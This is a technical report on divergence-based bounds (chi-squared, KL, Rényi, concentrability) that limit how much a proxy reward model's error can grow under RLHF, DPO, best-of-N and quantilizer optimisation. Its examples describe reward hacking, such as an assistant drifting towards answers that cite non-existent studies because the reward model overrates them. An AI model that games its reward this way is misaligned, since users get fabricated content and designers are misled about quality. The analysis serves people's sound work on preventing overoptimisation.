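# Concentrability coefficients and chi-squared divergence in bounds on reward-model optimisation

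## The proxy reward, the true reward and the reference policy

Concentrability coefficients and the chi-squared divergence are closely related measures of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Researchers in reinforcement learning use them to bound the damage that an imperfect reward can do. A designer often cannot observe the true reward, which is what they want the system to maximise, so they optimise a proxy reward, which is a learned or hand-written score. The proxy may be accurate on the outputs the system produced before optimisation but much less accurate on those it produces afterwards. Researchers use these measures to convert the proxy's error on the earlier outputs into a bound on its error on the later ones.

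Most recent work on the subject concerns language models. A language model is a policy π, which gives a probability π(y|x) to each response y to a prompt x. The model before optimisation is the reference policy, π_ref. The true reward of a response is r*(x, y) and its proxy reward is r̂(x, y).

### From human preferences to an optimised policy

Proxy rewards for language models usually come from human judgement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. They started with a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Paid labellers then compared pairs of summaries of the same post and picked the better one, and the team released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. The team used these choices to train a reward model, a copy of the fine-tuned network with an extra output layer that gives each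 post and summary a single number.

People disagree about summaries (on a subset of the comparisons the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time), so the training method has to allow for noise. It does so through the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one response depend on the difference between two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

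Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. The response with the higher reward has a 73% chance of being preferred if the difference is 1, and 88% if it is 2. Training adjusts r̂ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)) over the dataset, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one.

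That formula uses only differences in reward between responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two rewards that differ by an amount depending only on the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. Preferences therefore don't determine the level of the reward, and the difference between proxy and true reward has no definite size until that level is fixed. One way to fix it is to require the two rewards to have the same average over the reference policy's responses to each prompt.

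With a reward model in hand, the designer can optimise against it in several ways. Stiennon and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which repeatedly samples responses and shifts the policy's probabilities towards those with high scores. They did not maximise the score alone. Their objective was

E_π[r̂] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where E_π is an average over the policy's own responses, KL is a measure of distance from the reference policy (defined below) and β sets the price of that distance. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the summaries close to those on which the reward model had trained.

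Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does without a separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution,

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

in which Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r̂ = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes a difference. The designer can then put β log(π/π_ref) in the place of the reward and train the policy on the preference pairs directly. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents DPO as a way round the difficulty of training a reliable reward model. It removes the separate network, but the policy now carries an implicit reward, fitted to the same limited data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, accordingly treat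 DPO and classical RLHF as open to the same failure.

Best-of-N draws N responses from the reference policy, scores each with the proxy and returns the one with the highest score. This does not change the model's weights, but it does define a new policy, because it returns high-scoring responses more often than the reference policy produces them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse it as a policy in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*.

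The usual theoretical assumption that both responses in every labelled pair came from a single reference policy, π_ref, is somewhat idealised. Stiennon and colleagues drew their responses from the initial policy, the current policy, human-written summaries and various baselines. DPO users often take a public dataset without having the model that generated it, and Rafailov and colleagues advise them to fit a substitute reference model to the preferred responses. In either case, the π_ref in a bound should be the distribution on which the proxy's error was measured, which may differ from the model where training started.

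### Why a small average error is not enough

Suppose that a company trains an assistant to answer medical questions, and that the true reward is the quality of an answer on a ten-point scale. The reward model scores every answer correctly, except that it gives five points too many to any answer that cites a non-existent study. The reference policy produces one such answer in 10,000. The proxy's mean squared error on reference answers is then 25/10,000, and its root-mean-square error is 0.05 points, which looks excellent. A test on 1,000 fresh answers from the reference policy has about a 90% chance of containing no answer that cites a non-existent study.

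Suppose the company optimises the assistant against this reward model. Answers with invented studies score well, so they become more common, until half of all answers contain one. The proxy now overstates the average quality of the answers by 2.5 points, fifty times its error on the reference policy. The reward model has not changed, but the distribution of answers has moved towards those it overrates.

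This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data but badly on fresh data from the same source, and which a held-out test set can expose. The medical reward model need not overfit to have this problem. Its error on fresh reference answers is 0.05, and a test set would measure that small error correctly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues call the problem "causal or counterfactual". The labelled data do not cover every response the policy could choose, so nobody can tell from those data what would happen if it chose the missing ones. As evidence, they cite online methods, which reduce the problem by gathering new feedback during training.

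The two faults overlap. More labelled answers from the reference policy would eventually include some invented studies, and a reward model trained on those answers would improve. Huang, Zhan and colleagues also argue that part of the problem comes from algorithms that use their data poorly.

Overoptimisation here means further optimisation of the proxy that lowers the true reward. Several groups have measured this effect. A large gap between the proxy's gain and the true gain does not prove that it has happened, because the true reward of the assistant's answers might have risen by one point while the proxy reward rose by three and a half.

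### The definitions

The formulas below leave out the prompt. E_ref is an average over responses from the reference policy and E_π over responses from the optimised policy. Logarithms are natural, so KL divergence is measured in nats.

| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio, w | π(y) / π_ref(y) | How many times likelier the response is under the optimised policy than under the reference policy. |
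| Reward error, ε | √E_ref[(r̂ − r*)²] | The root-mean-square size of the proxy's mistakes on reference responses. |
| Proxy–true gap | E_π[r̂] − E_π[r*] | The amount by which the proxy overstates the optimised policy's average true reward. |
| Regret | E_π*[r*] − E_π[r*] | The true reward that the learned policy gives up relative to a comparator policy π*, the policy that serves as its yardstick. |
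| KL divergence | E_π[log w] | The average logarithm of the density ratio on the optimised policy's responses. |
| Chi-squared divergence | E_ref[(w − 1)²] | The average squared distance of the density ratio from 1 on reference responses. |
| Concentrability (coverage) coefficient, C | E_π[w] | The average density ratio on the optimised policy's responses. |
| Maximum ratio, C_max | max w | The largest density ratio of any response. |
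| Rényi divergence of order α | log E_ref[w^α] / (α − 1) | A family of measures in which a higher α puts more weight on the largest ratios. |

C equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, so either one determines the other. The chi-squared divergence is E_ref[(w − 1)²], which expands to E_ref[w²] − 2E_ref[w] + 1. The average of w under the reference policy is always 1, because w only redistributes probability, so the expression equals E_ref[w²] − 1. E_ref[w²] is the same as the average of w under the optimised policy, which is C. A policy identical to the reference has C = 1. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is log C, and the Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL as α approaches 1. If the optimised policy can produce a response that has zero probability under the reference policy, all of these measures are infinite except the Rényi divergences of order below 1.

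In the medical example, w is 5,000 for an answer with an invented study and about one half for any other. Half of the optimised policy's answers are of each kind, so C is about 2,500 and the chi-squared divergence is C − 1. C_max is 5,000. The KL divergence is only 3.9 nats, because it averages the logarithm of w, which is 8.5 when w is 5,000. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is 7.8 nats.

In this report, the chi-squared divergence is always E_ref[(w − 1)²]. Huang, Zhan and colleagues define it as ½E_ref[(w − 1)²], so in their notation C equals 1 plus twice the divergence. A few lines later they use the same symbol for E_π[w], which is C itself, and remark that the change of scale and shift does not matter in a penalty. It does matter when copying a value of β, because the same β penalises deviation twice as heavily with E_π[w] as with ½E_ref[(w − 1)²].

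Huang, Zhan and colleagues average C over prompts, whereas Huang, Block and colleagues define both C and ε separately for each prompt. The average can be modest even if the policy has moved very far from the reference policy on a few prompts. Huang, Block and colleagues define ε using mean squared error as the most common formulation, but concede that it may not be the tightest, in which case bounds built on it would be conservative.

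### The origin in reinforcement learning

Concentrability coefficients are older than language models and come from the study of multi-step tasks, in which each action affects the next state. Many algorithms for such tasks estimate a value function, a prediction of the long-run reward from each state, and improve the estimate over many rounds. Each round adds error, and theorists wanted to know how much the accumulated error worsens the final policy.

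Early bounds used the largest error at any state. Munos (2003), in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, objected that such bounds had little practical use, because regression methods minimise an average squared error and may leave a large error at some states. He proved bounds in terms of the average instead. That average is taken over a distribution of states, and the final policy visits states with a different distribution from the training data, so a bound has to account for the difference.

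Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, set out two assumptions. The stricter one, which they trace to Munos, is that no action in any state makes a next state more than a fixed number of times as likely as it is under the sampling distribution. They acknowledge that this excludes systems with deterministic transitions. The weaker one takes the largest density ratio, relative to the sampling distribution, that any sequence of policies could produce after each number of steps, and requires a discounted average of these ratios to be finite.

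Both assumptions use a maximum. In *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (2010), Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári replaced it with the expected squared density ratio, which is the form of C. Their coefficient is the square root of C. They illustrate the gain with a chain of N states, uniform sampling and a policy that drifts to one end, where the maximum ratio tends to N and their coefficient to √N. C therefore tends to N in this example, the same as the maximum. Averaging helps when the policy rarely reaches the extreme ratios. For example, a response with a ratio of 5,000 that makes up 1% of the policy's output adds 50 to C, while C_max is at least 5,000.

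Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an assumption of this kind is necessary. In the simple version they used, a single number C_max limits the density ratio for every distribution of states and actions that any policy could produce at any step. Under further conditions on the class of value functions, the amount of data their guarantees require grows in proportion to C_max. They also proved that without any restriction on the dynamics of the task, no data distribution can guarantee learning from a polynomial number of samples. Guarantees for tasks with many steps therefore need some condition of this sort, however they are proved.

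Chen and Jiang's condition covers every policy, including bad ones. A guarantee of this type needs all-policy coverage because it depends on the worst coefficient among all the candidates. Jamieson states the assumption in the same form and notes the same limitation in course notes from the University of Washington. Single-policy coverage is a much weaker requirement, because the guarantee depends only on the comparator policy's coefficient. Algorithms typically achieve this guarantee through pessimism, which means lowering a policy's estimated reward in proportion to the uncertainty of the estimate.

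The setting is simpler when a language model gives one response to each prompt. Theorists usually treat the whole response as a single action, so there are no later states, and the coefficient compares π with π_ref directly.

### Four questions for the user of a bound

Someone who wants to know how far to trust a reward model with a known ε after optimisation must first decide which divergence suits the model's errors, since KL, C and C_max can differ greatly for the same policy. They then need to know how large that divergence is for the method in use, whether that is best-of-16 or a long run of reinforcement learning. They also need to know what guarantee follows, because a limit on the gap between proxy and true reward is weaker than a guarantee that the optimised policy is good. Finally, they need to know whether the resulting bound is close to the actual error or too far above it to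 guide a decision.

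## Deriving the basic bound

The designer can't calculate the proxy's average error on the optimised policy's responses directly, because that would require knowing the true reward of every response. The basic bound limits that error using only two numbers, ε and C.

### Reweighting the error

Write e(y) = r̂(y) − r*(y) for the proxy's error on response y to a single prompt. The average size of the error under the optimised policy is

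E_π|e| = Σ π(y)·|e(y)|.

Multiplying and dividing each term by π_ref(y) turns this into an average over the reference policy's responses, weighted by the density ratio:

E_π|e| = Σ π_ref(y)·w(y)·|e(y)| = E_ref[w·|e|].

Statisticians call this step a change of measure. It is exact, but it requires the reference policy to give some probability to every response that the optimised policy can produce. Otherwise, as Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) explain in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, statistics gathered under the reference policy place no limit on how low the true reward could be for a response that the policy never produces.

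The second step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares:

E_ref[w·|e|] ≤ √E_ref[w²] · √E_ref[e²].

E_ref[w²] is C, and the other factor is ε. The bound is therefore

E_π|r̂ − r*| ≤ √C · ε.

The proxy–true gap is E_π[e]. Positive and negative errors can cancel in this average, so it is never larger than E_π|e| and obeys the same bound. In the medical assistant example, ε was 0.05 points and C was about 2,500. The bound is therefore √C × ε = 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 points, which is how much the proxy actually overstated the answers' scores.

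The same two steps work for many prompts at once if every average, including C, also runs over prompts. Huang, Block and colleagues use the inequality for any error function but state it only up to a constant. They have 1 + D under the square root, where D is half the usual chi-squared divergence. Since C = 1 + 2D, the missing constant is at most √2. The inequality needs no constant if √C replaces √(1 + D).

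### An example with three responses

Suppose that the reference policy has three possible responses, and that optimisation might lead to either of two policies, P and Q.

| Response | π_ref | Error | P | w for P | Q | w for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Uncommon | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.33 | 0.5 | 5.56 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 1 | 0.2 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The mean squared error under the reference policy is 0.09 × 0.1² + 0.01 × 1² = 0.0109, so ε is about 0.104. For P, C is 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.3 × 3.33 + 0.2 × 20, or about 5.28, and the bound is √5.28 × 0.104 = 0.240. The true average error is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.230, so the bound exceeds it by only about 4%.

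For Q, C is about 3.06 and the bound is 0.182, but the true average error is 0.05. Q never produces the rare response, which accounts for 92% of the mean squared error. C measures how far a policy has moved but not whether it has moved towards the proxy's mistakes, so the bound must hold even if it has.

### The centred version

The basic bound has a flaw that shows up when no optimisation has taken place. If π = π_ref, then C = 1 and the bound is 0.104, although the average error in the example is only 0.019. A constant offset makes this much worse. If the proxy scored every response one point higher, ε would rise to 1.02 and the bound for P to 2.35. The offset does not change which policy scores best, so it does not affect the damage optimisation does.

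It is better to bound the change in the average error as the policy moves away from the reference. Let ē be the average error under the reference policy. Then

E_π[e] − E_ref[e] = E_ref[(w − 1)·e] = E_ref[(w − 1)·(e − ē)].

The last step subtracts a constant from e, which makes no difference because w − 1 averages zero under the reference policy. Cauchy–Schwarz now gives

|E_π[e] − E_ref[e]| ≤ √(chi-squared) · sd_ref(e),

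where sd_ref(e) is the standard deviation of the error on reference responses. The right-hand side is zero when π = π_ref, and a constant offset doesn't affect it.

This result is the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins inequality, and *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2020) states it in that general form. *A Bilateral Bound on the Mean-Square Error for Estimation in Model Mismatch* (2023) states that the chi-squared divergence equals the largest value, over all error functions, of the squared change divided by the variance. Knowing only the two policies and the standard deviation of the error is therefore not enough to prove a smaller bound.

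In the example, the standard deviation is 0.103. For P, the centred bound on the change is 0.212, and the actual change is 0.211. Adding back the reference average of 0.019 gives a limit of 0.231 on the average error, compared with 0.240 from the basic bound. For Q, the limit falls from 0.182 to 0.166, which is still more than three times the actual average error.

The centred version is never looser. Since ε² = ē² + sd² and C = 1 + chi-squared, a further use of Cauchy–Schwarz gives

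|ē| + √(chi-squared)·sd ≤ √(1 + chi-squared) · √(ē² + sd²) = √C · ε.

*On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024), a work on models that move from one data source to another, makes the same comparison between two formulas for the chi-squared divergence. The variance formula is tighter than the mean-square formula because a variance is never larger than the mean square. Because the variance is centred, bounding the gap itself, rather than its change, also requires ē. The designer can estimate ē if they can get true-reward scores for a sample of reference responses.

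### When the bound is exact

The change in the average error is the covariance of w and e under the reference policy. It therefore equals the centred bound multiplied by the correlation between w and e. That correlation is 0.99 for P and 0.21 for Q, which is why the bound is accurate for P and loose for Q.

Equality holds when the correlation is 1, that is, when w − 1 is a positive multiple of the centred error, e − ē. The medical assistant meets this condition because its density ratio and the proxy's error each take one value on answers with invented studies and another on the rest. Equality in the basic bound instead requires w to be proportional to |e|. In the three-response example, a policy would have to give the common response probability 0, the uncommon one 0.47 and the rare one 0.53.

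An optimiser can reach the equality case without any knowledge of the errors. Suppose that it maximises E_π[r̂] − β · chi-squared. In terms of w, the objective is

E_ref[w·r̂] − β·E_ref[(w − 1)²], subject to E_ref[w] = 1.

At the maximum, r̂(y) − 2β(w(y) − 1) has the same value for every response. Averaging over the reference policy shows that this value is E_ref[r̂], so

w − 1 = (r̂ − E_ref[r̂]) / 2β.

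If the true reward is the same for every response, the proxy and its error differ only by a constant, so w − 1 is proportional to the centred error and the centred bound is exact. Optimisation cannot raise the true reward, so the whole increase in the proxy reward is error.

For example, suppose the true reward is zero everywhere, so that the proxy rewards are the errors in the table, and β = 0.025. The optimal policy is about (0.558, 0.236, 0.206), which is close to P. The average error rises by 0.211, exactly equal to the centred bound.

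The formula fails if it gives a response a negative probability, which happens when the proxy reward is more than 2β below its reference average. Huang, Block and colleagues give the general solution, which sets such probabilities to zero. Without the factor of one half in their definition of the divergence, the solution is w = max(0, (r̂ − λ)/2β), where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example, the original formula gives a negative probability when β is below 0.0095. At β = 0.005 the policy drops the common response and becomes (0, 0.09, 0.91), and the bound of 0.929 is slightly above the actual change of 0.900. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Risk-averse formulation* (2022) also requires that no reweighted probability be negative, but there the uncertainty is about the environment's behaviour instead of the reward.

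A common training method reaches the equality case with no explicit penalty. The trainer samples responses from the reference policy, keeps those that a grader passes and fine-tunes the model to imitate them. If the grader passes response y with probability q(y), the ideal result of this training has w = q/E_ref[q], so w − 1 is proportional to the centred pass rate. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that in a one-step task the relative increase in the pass rate equals the chi-squared divergence. In his example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the original policy picks them equally often. Training raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, a relative increase of 0.0001, and the divergence is also 0.0001. Russo's main results treat success as the real objective, so he counts the increase as an improvement. If the grader is only a proxy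 and the two options are equally good, the increase is entirely error.

True rewards usually vary. If the chi-squared penalty cuts no probability to zero, w still rises linearly with the proxy, so the relevant correlation is between the proxy and its error. If the errors are uncorrelated with the true reward and make up a quarter of the proxy's variance, that correlation is 0.5 and the gap changes by half of what the bound allows.

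Liu and colleagues approach the worst case from the other side. They fix a policy and look for the true reward that would be worst for it, given that reward's correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. They study agents that act over many steps, so their w compares how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. The worst true reward turns out to be a linear function of w and the proxy, and it falls as w rises. If both rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the optimised policy's average true reward in this worst case is

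r·E_π[r̂] − √(1 − r²) · √(chi-squared − E_π[r̂]²).

The first term is the part of the true reward that the proxy predicts. The second applies the centred bound to the remainder, and is smaller than the plain version because of the subtraction under the root. The remainder is uncorrelated with the proxy, so a policy shift that only follows the proxy cannot affect the remainder.

### Preference data

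Since preference labels fix only differences in reward, Huang, Zhan and colleagues state their version of the bound for pairs of responses to the same prompt. Draw two responses, y and y′, independently from the reference policy, and define the pair error by

ε_pair² = E[(e(y) − e(y′))²].

Now draw y from the optimised policy instead and leave y′ as it was. Only the first response has a new distribution, so the density ratio of the pair is w(y), and the same two steps as before give

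E|e(y) − e(y′)| ≤ √C · ε_pair.

This is their Lemma 5.1, which they state up to a constant. The left-hand side is at least the change in average error, so the lemma bounds how much more the proxy overrates the optimised policy's responses than the reference policy's.

The mean squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance, so for a single prompt ε_pair is √2 times the standard deviation of the error. In the three-response example, ε_pair is 0.145 and the pair bound for P is 0.334. The average difference within a pair is 0.235, and the change in the average error is 0.211. Someone who has measured ε_pair and cares only about that change can get a tighter bound from the centred version, which becomes √(chi-squared/2) · ε_pair and gives 0.212.

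If the designer shifts the true reward so that its reference average matches the proxy's on every prompt, then ē is zero and the standard deviation is ε, so √(chi-squared) · ε bounds the proxy–true gap itself.

The precise version of the lemma multiplies √C · ε_pair by 2V_max/R_max, where R_max is the range of the true reward and V_max is the largest difference in implicit reward that any candidate policy can assign between two responses. The extra factor comes from clipping. True differences never exceed R_max, so Huang, Zhan and colleagues clip the estimated differences at 2R_max before measuring the pair error, so that their estimate of this error doesn't depend on V_max. The policy still optimises the unclipped reward, so the proof must also account for what clipping removed. A difference reaches the cut-off only if the proxy is wrong by at least R_max, which is rare when the pair error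 is small. Each such case adds at most V_max to the error, and a second use of Cauchy–Schwarz limits the total added to V_max/R_max times the original bound. This gives a factor of 1 + V_max/R_max, which they round up to 2V_max/R_max. If V_max is no more than 2R_max, clipping never takes effect and the factor is 1.

The designer cannot observe ε_pair directly but can bound it using the number of labelled comparisons. If the candidate policies include the one that would be optimal under the true reward and the same penalty, the bound proved by Huang, Zhan and colleagues shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of comparisons. It also grows exponentially with R_max, which they describe as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, labellers pick the better response 99.3% of the time when the rewards differ by 5 and 99.8% of the time when they differ by 6, and telling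 those rates apart takes a great many comparisons.

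## Choosing a divergence that suits the reward error

The bound √C · ε uses the root-mean-square size of the proxy's mistakes. Other error measures give other bounds, each with its own measure of how far the policy has moved. A designer who can rule out very large mistakes can use KL divergence, which often stays small when C is large. If only the average size of the mistakes is known, the bound has to use the maximum ratio, which may be enormous.

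### Hölder's inequality and the Rényi divergences

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is a special case of Hölder's inequality. For any order α above 1, let m = α/(α − 1). Then

E_π|e| = E_ref[w·|e|] ≤ (E_ref[w^α])^(1/α) · (E_ref[|e|^m])^(1/m).

By the definition of the Rényi divergence D_α, E_ref[w^α] equals exp((α − 1)·D_α), so the bound becomes

E_π|e| ≤ exp((α − 1)·D_α/α) · (E_ref[|e|^m])^(1/m).

When α is 2, m is also 2 and the bound is √C · ε. When α is 3, m is 1.5. As α grows without limit, m falls to 1 and the bound becomes C_max · E_ref|e|, the maximum ratio times the mean absolute error. As α approaches 1, m grows without limit and the bound approaches the largest error of any response, which is valid but rarely useful.

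A large m gives more weight to rare, large errors. Raising α lowers m, which weakens the assumption about the error but makes the measure of policy movement stricter. For example, if the error exceeds t with probability t^(−1.5) for every t above 1, its mean is finite but its variance is infinite, so the chi-squared bound is infinite. Its moments of order below 1.5 are finite, so any α above 3 gives a finite bound if D_α is finite.

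All these bounds hold at once, so a designer who knows several moments of the error can calculate a bound from each and keep the smallest. For policy P in the three-response example, the bound is 0.32 at order 1.5, 0.24 at orders 2 and 3, and 0.38 with the maximum ratio. The actual average error is 0.23.

The order also determines which policy has the highest proxy reward under a limit on D_α. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this policy has w proportional to (r̂ − t)^(1/(α − 1)) where r̂ exceeds a threshold t, and w = 0 elsewhere. At order 2, this is the linear rule of the chi-squared penalty. As the order increases, the exponent shrinks towards zero and w becomes nearly the same for every response above the threshold.

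### Quantilizers and the maximum ratio

A policy with a constant w above a threshold picks at random from the top fraction q of the reference policy's responses, as ranked by the proxy. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called such an agent a quantilizer in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016). Her abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), motivates the idea with an agent that is tasked with making money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash.

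The density ratio of a quantilizer is 1/q on the responses it can choose and zero elsewhere, so C_max = 1/q and

E_π|e| ≤ E_ref|e| / q.

The same argument covers any harm that is never negative. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% causes at most 100 times the reference policy's average harm. The designer needs to know only that average, not which responses cause the harm or how bad the worst one is. The guarantee fails for any policy with a larger maximum ratio, because the harm might come entirely from the response whose probability rose by the largest factor. Among the policies that satisfy it, the quantilizer has the highest proxy reward, because it gives the top-scoring responses as much probability as the limit allows.

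In the medical assistant example, the mean absolute error was 5/10,000, or 0.0005 points. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% therefore has an average error of at most 0.05 points. If every answer with an invented study scores in the top 1%, these answers make up 1% of the quantilizer's output, and the average error is exactly 0.05. The root-mean-square bound is √100 × 0.05 = 0.5 points, ten times the actual average. All Rényi divergences of a quantilizer equal log(1/q), so the designer can use the highest order, which requires the weakest assumption about the error, without loosening the bound.

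A smaller q raises the proxy reward but also raises the limit on the error. Suppose the proxy rewards of reference responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the mean absolute error is 0.01. Subtracting 0.01/q from the average proxy reward gives a guaranteed average true reward of 1.65 for the top 10%, 1.93 for the top 3% and 1.67 for the top 1%. For the top 0.1% it is −6.6, which is too low to be useful. *When to use quantilization* argues that quantilizing works best if some fairly common actions do much better than imitating the demonstrator, and that imitation is otherwise the better choice.

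### KL divergence and exponential moments

Since a very large ratio on a rare response adds little to KL divergence, a bound that uses KL requires a much stronger assumption about the error. For any function h of the response,

E_π[h] − KL = E_π[log(e^h / w)] ≤ log E_π[e^h / w] ≤ log E_ref[e^h].

The first inequality holds because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. The second holds because dividing by w turns an average under π into one under π_ref. This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Setting h = λ(e − ē), where λ is any positive number and ē is the average error under the reference policy, gives

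E_π[e] − ē ≤ (KL + log E_ref[exp(λ(e − ē))]) / λ.

The quantity inside the logarithm is an exponential moment of the error. It is finite only if large positive errors become rare at least exponentially fast. A common assumption is that the error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, meaning that the logarithm is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ, as it would be for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is then at most KL/λ + λσ²/2. It is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, which gives

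E_π[e] − ē ≤ σ · √(2·KL).

If the errors all lie in an interval of width b, they are sub-Gaussian with σ = b/2, and the bound is b·√(KL/2). If the errors are sub-gamma, they have a somewhat heavier, roughly exponential tail with an extra scale parameter c, and the bound is σ·√(2·KL) + c·KL.

For small changes in policy, 2·KL is close to the chi-squared divergence, so with normal errors the KL bound and the centred chi-squared bound nearly agree. The difference between them grows as the policy changes more. The optimised medical assistant had a KL divergence of 3.9 nats and a C of about 2,500. If its proxy's errors had been normal with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, the KL bound would have been 0.14 points and the chi-squared bound 2.5 points.

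The assistant's actual average error was 2.5 points, because its errors were far from normally distributed, with most at zero and a few at 5. Such errors are still sub-Gaussian, but the smallest σ that satisfies the definition is 1.16, more than twenty times the standard deviation. The KL bound is then 3.3 points, which is correct but looser than the chi-squared bound. Substituting a measured standard deviation for σ is therefore a serious mistake. A sample of reference responses can't establish σ either, since σ depends on errors too rare to appear in the sample.

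The Donsker–Varadhan bound is exact when w is proportional to exp(λe). A KL penalty makes w proportional to exp(r̂/β). If the true reward is constant, KL-penalised optimisation therefore reaches the worst case for this bound, just as chi-squared-penalised optimisation does for the centred bound.

### Carrying results from the proxy to the true reward

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, applies these inequalities to the proxy reward. Earlier experiments had found that the gain in proxy reward grows roughly with the square root of KL. Mroueh shows that this gain is at most σ·√(2·KL) for any policy, regardless of the training algorithm, where σ now describes the proxy's scores on reference responses.

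He then asks what happens to the true reward. Let π be the best policy for the proxy under a KL penalty with price β, and let π̃ be the best policy for the true reward under the same penalty. A rearrangement of his result gives a floor under the growth of the error:

E_π[e] − ē ≥ β · log E_π̃[exp((e − ē)/β)].

The proxy must therefore overrate π by at least this much more than it overrates the reference policy. If the right-hand side is at least δ times the KL divergence of π̃ from the reference policy, for some positive δ, then the gain in true reward is at most

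σ·√(2·KL(π‖π_ref)) − δ·KL(π̃‖π_ref).

As both policies move away from the reference, the first term grows more slowly than the second, so the upper bound on the true reward rises and then falls. Mroueh offers this as an explanation of overoptimisation. An upper bound does not guarantee that the true reward improves. The designer also cannot check the assumption about δ, which depends on the best policy for the unknown true reward.

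Mroueh's result for best-of-N comes closer to a guarantee. Suppose the proxy is within B of the true reward on every possible response. The average error can then change by at most 2B times the total variation distance, which is half the average of |w − 1| under the reference policy and never exceeds 1. The true gain is therefore within 2B of the proxy gain. Mroueh notes that if the upper tail of the reference scores is at least as heavy as a normal distribution's, the proxy gain keeps growing with N, so the true reward eventually improves too. The argument's main weakness is that B must bound the error even on responses that nobody has sampled.

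Mroueh also proves a bound with Rényi divergences of order between 0 and 1, which Hölder's inequality does not cover. If the reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ_ref under the reference policy and σ_π under the optimised policy, the gain is at most

√(2·((1 − α)·σ_π² + α·σ_ref²)·D_α/α).

This bound can be smaller than the KL bound if the optimised policy's rewards vary little. For the proxy reward, a designer can estimate this variation by sampling from the optimised policy. For the error, σ_π would depend on the proxy's mistakes after optimisation, which the designer does not know.

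### Catastrophic Goodhart

The KL bound is infinite if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the problem lies in KL itself, not just in the proof of the bound. They prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution of proxy reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

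Their construction is simple. Choose a high threshold t and increase the probabilities of all responses that score above it, by a common factor, until together they have probability c/t. These responses score more than t, so they add at least about c to the average. The cost in KL is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/p(t)),

where p(t) is the probability that a reference response scores above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t rises, while the gain stays at c or more.

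When c = 100 and p(t) = t^(−3), a tail with finite variance, a threshold of one million gives a policy that puts probability 0.0001 on responses above the threshold. Its average proxy reward rises by about 150, and its KL divergence is about 0.003 nats. If instead p(t) = e^(−t), which is not heavy-tailed, the same construction raises the average by about 100 with a KL divergence of close to 100 nats.

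Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, where each token extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished response. They also prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average returns to the reference policy's average as KL goes to zero. Together, these results describe a case in which the proxy reward grows without limit, KL goes to zero and the true reward ends up no higher than before optimisation. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

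The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on training dynamics, and that with an ordinary KL penalty the proxy reward and KL may both grow. They consider the failure more likely when the designer caps KL at a fixed value.

They also study an optimiser that accepts only responses scoring above a threshold. This is a quantilizer whose q shrinks as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the accepted responses falls back to the reference average as the threshold rises. The quantilizer bound is consistent with this because 1/q grows without limit.

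A limit on the chi-squared divergence prevents the failure whenever the error has a finite variance. By the centred bound, raising the average error by G requires a chi-squared divergence of at least (G/sd_ref(e))², so the divergence cannot approach zero for a fixed G. In the example with the t^(−3) tail, C is about ten billion.

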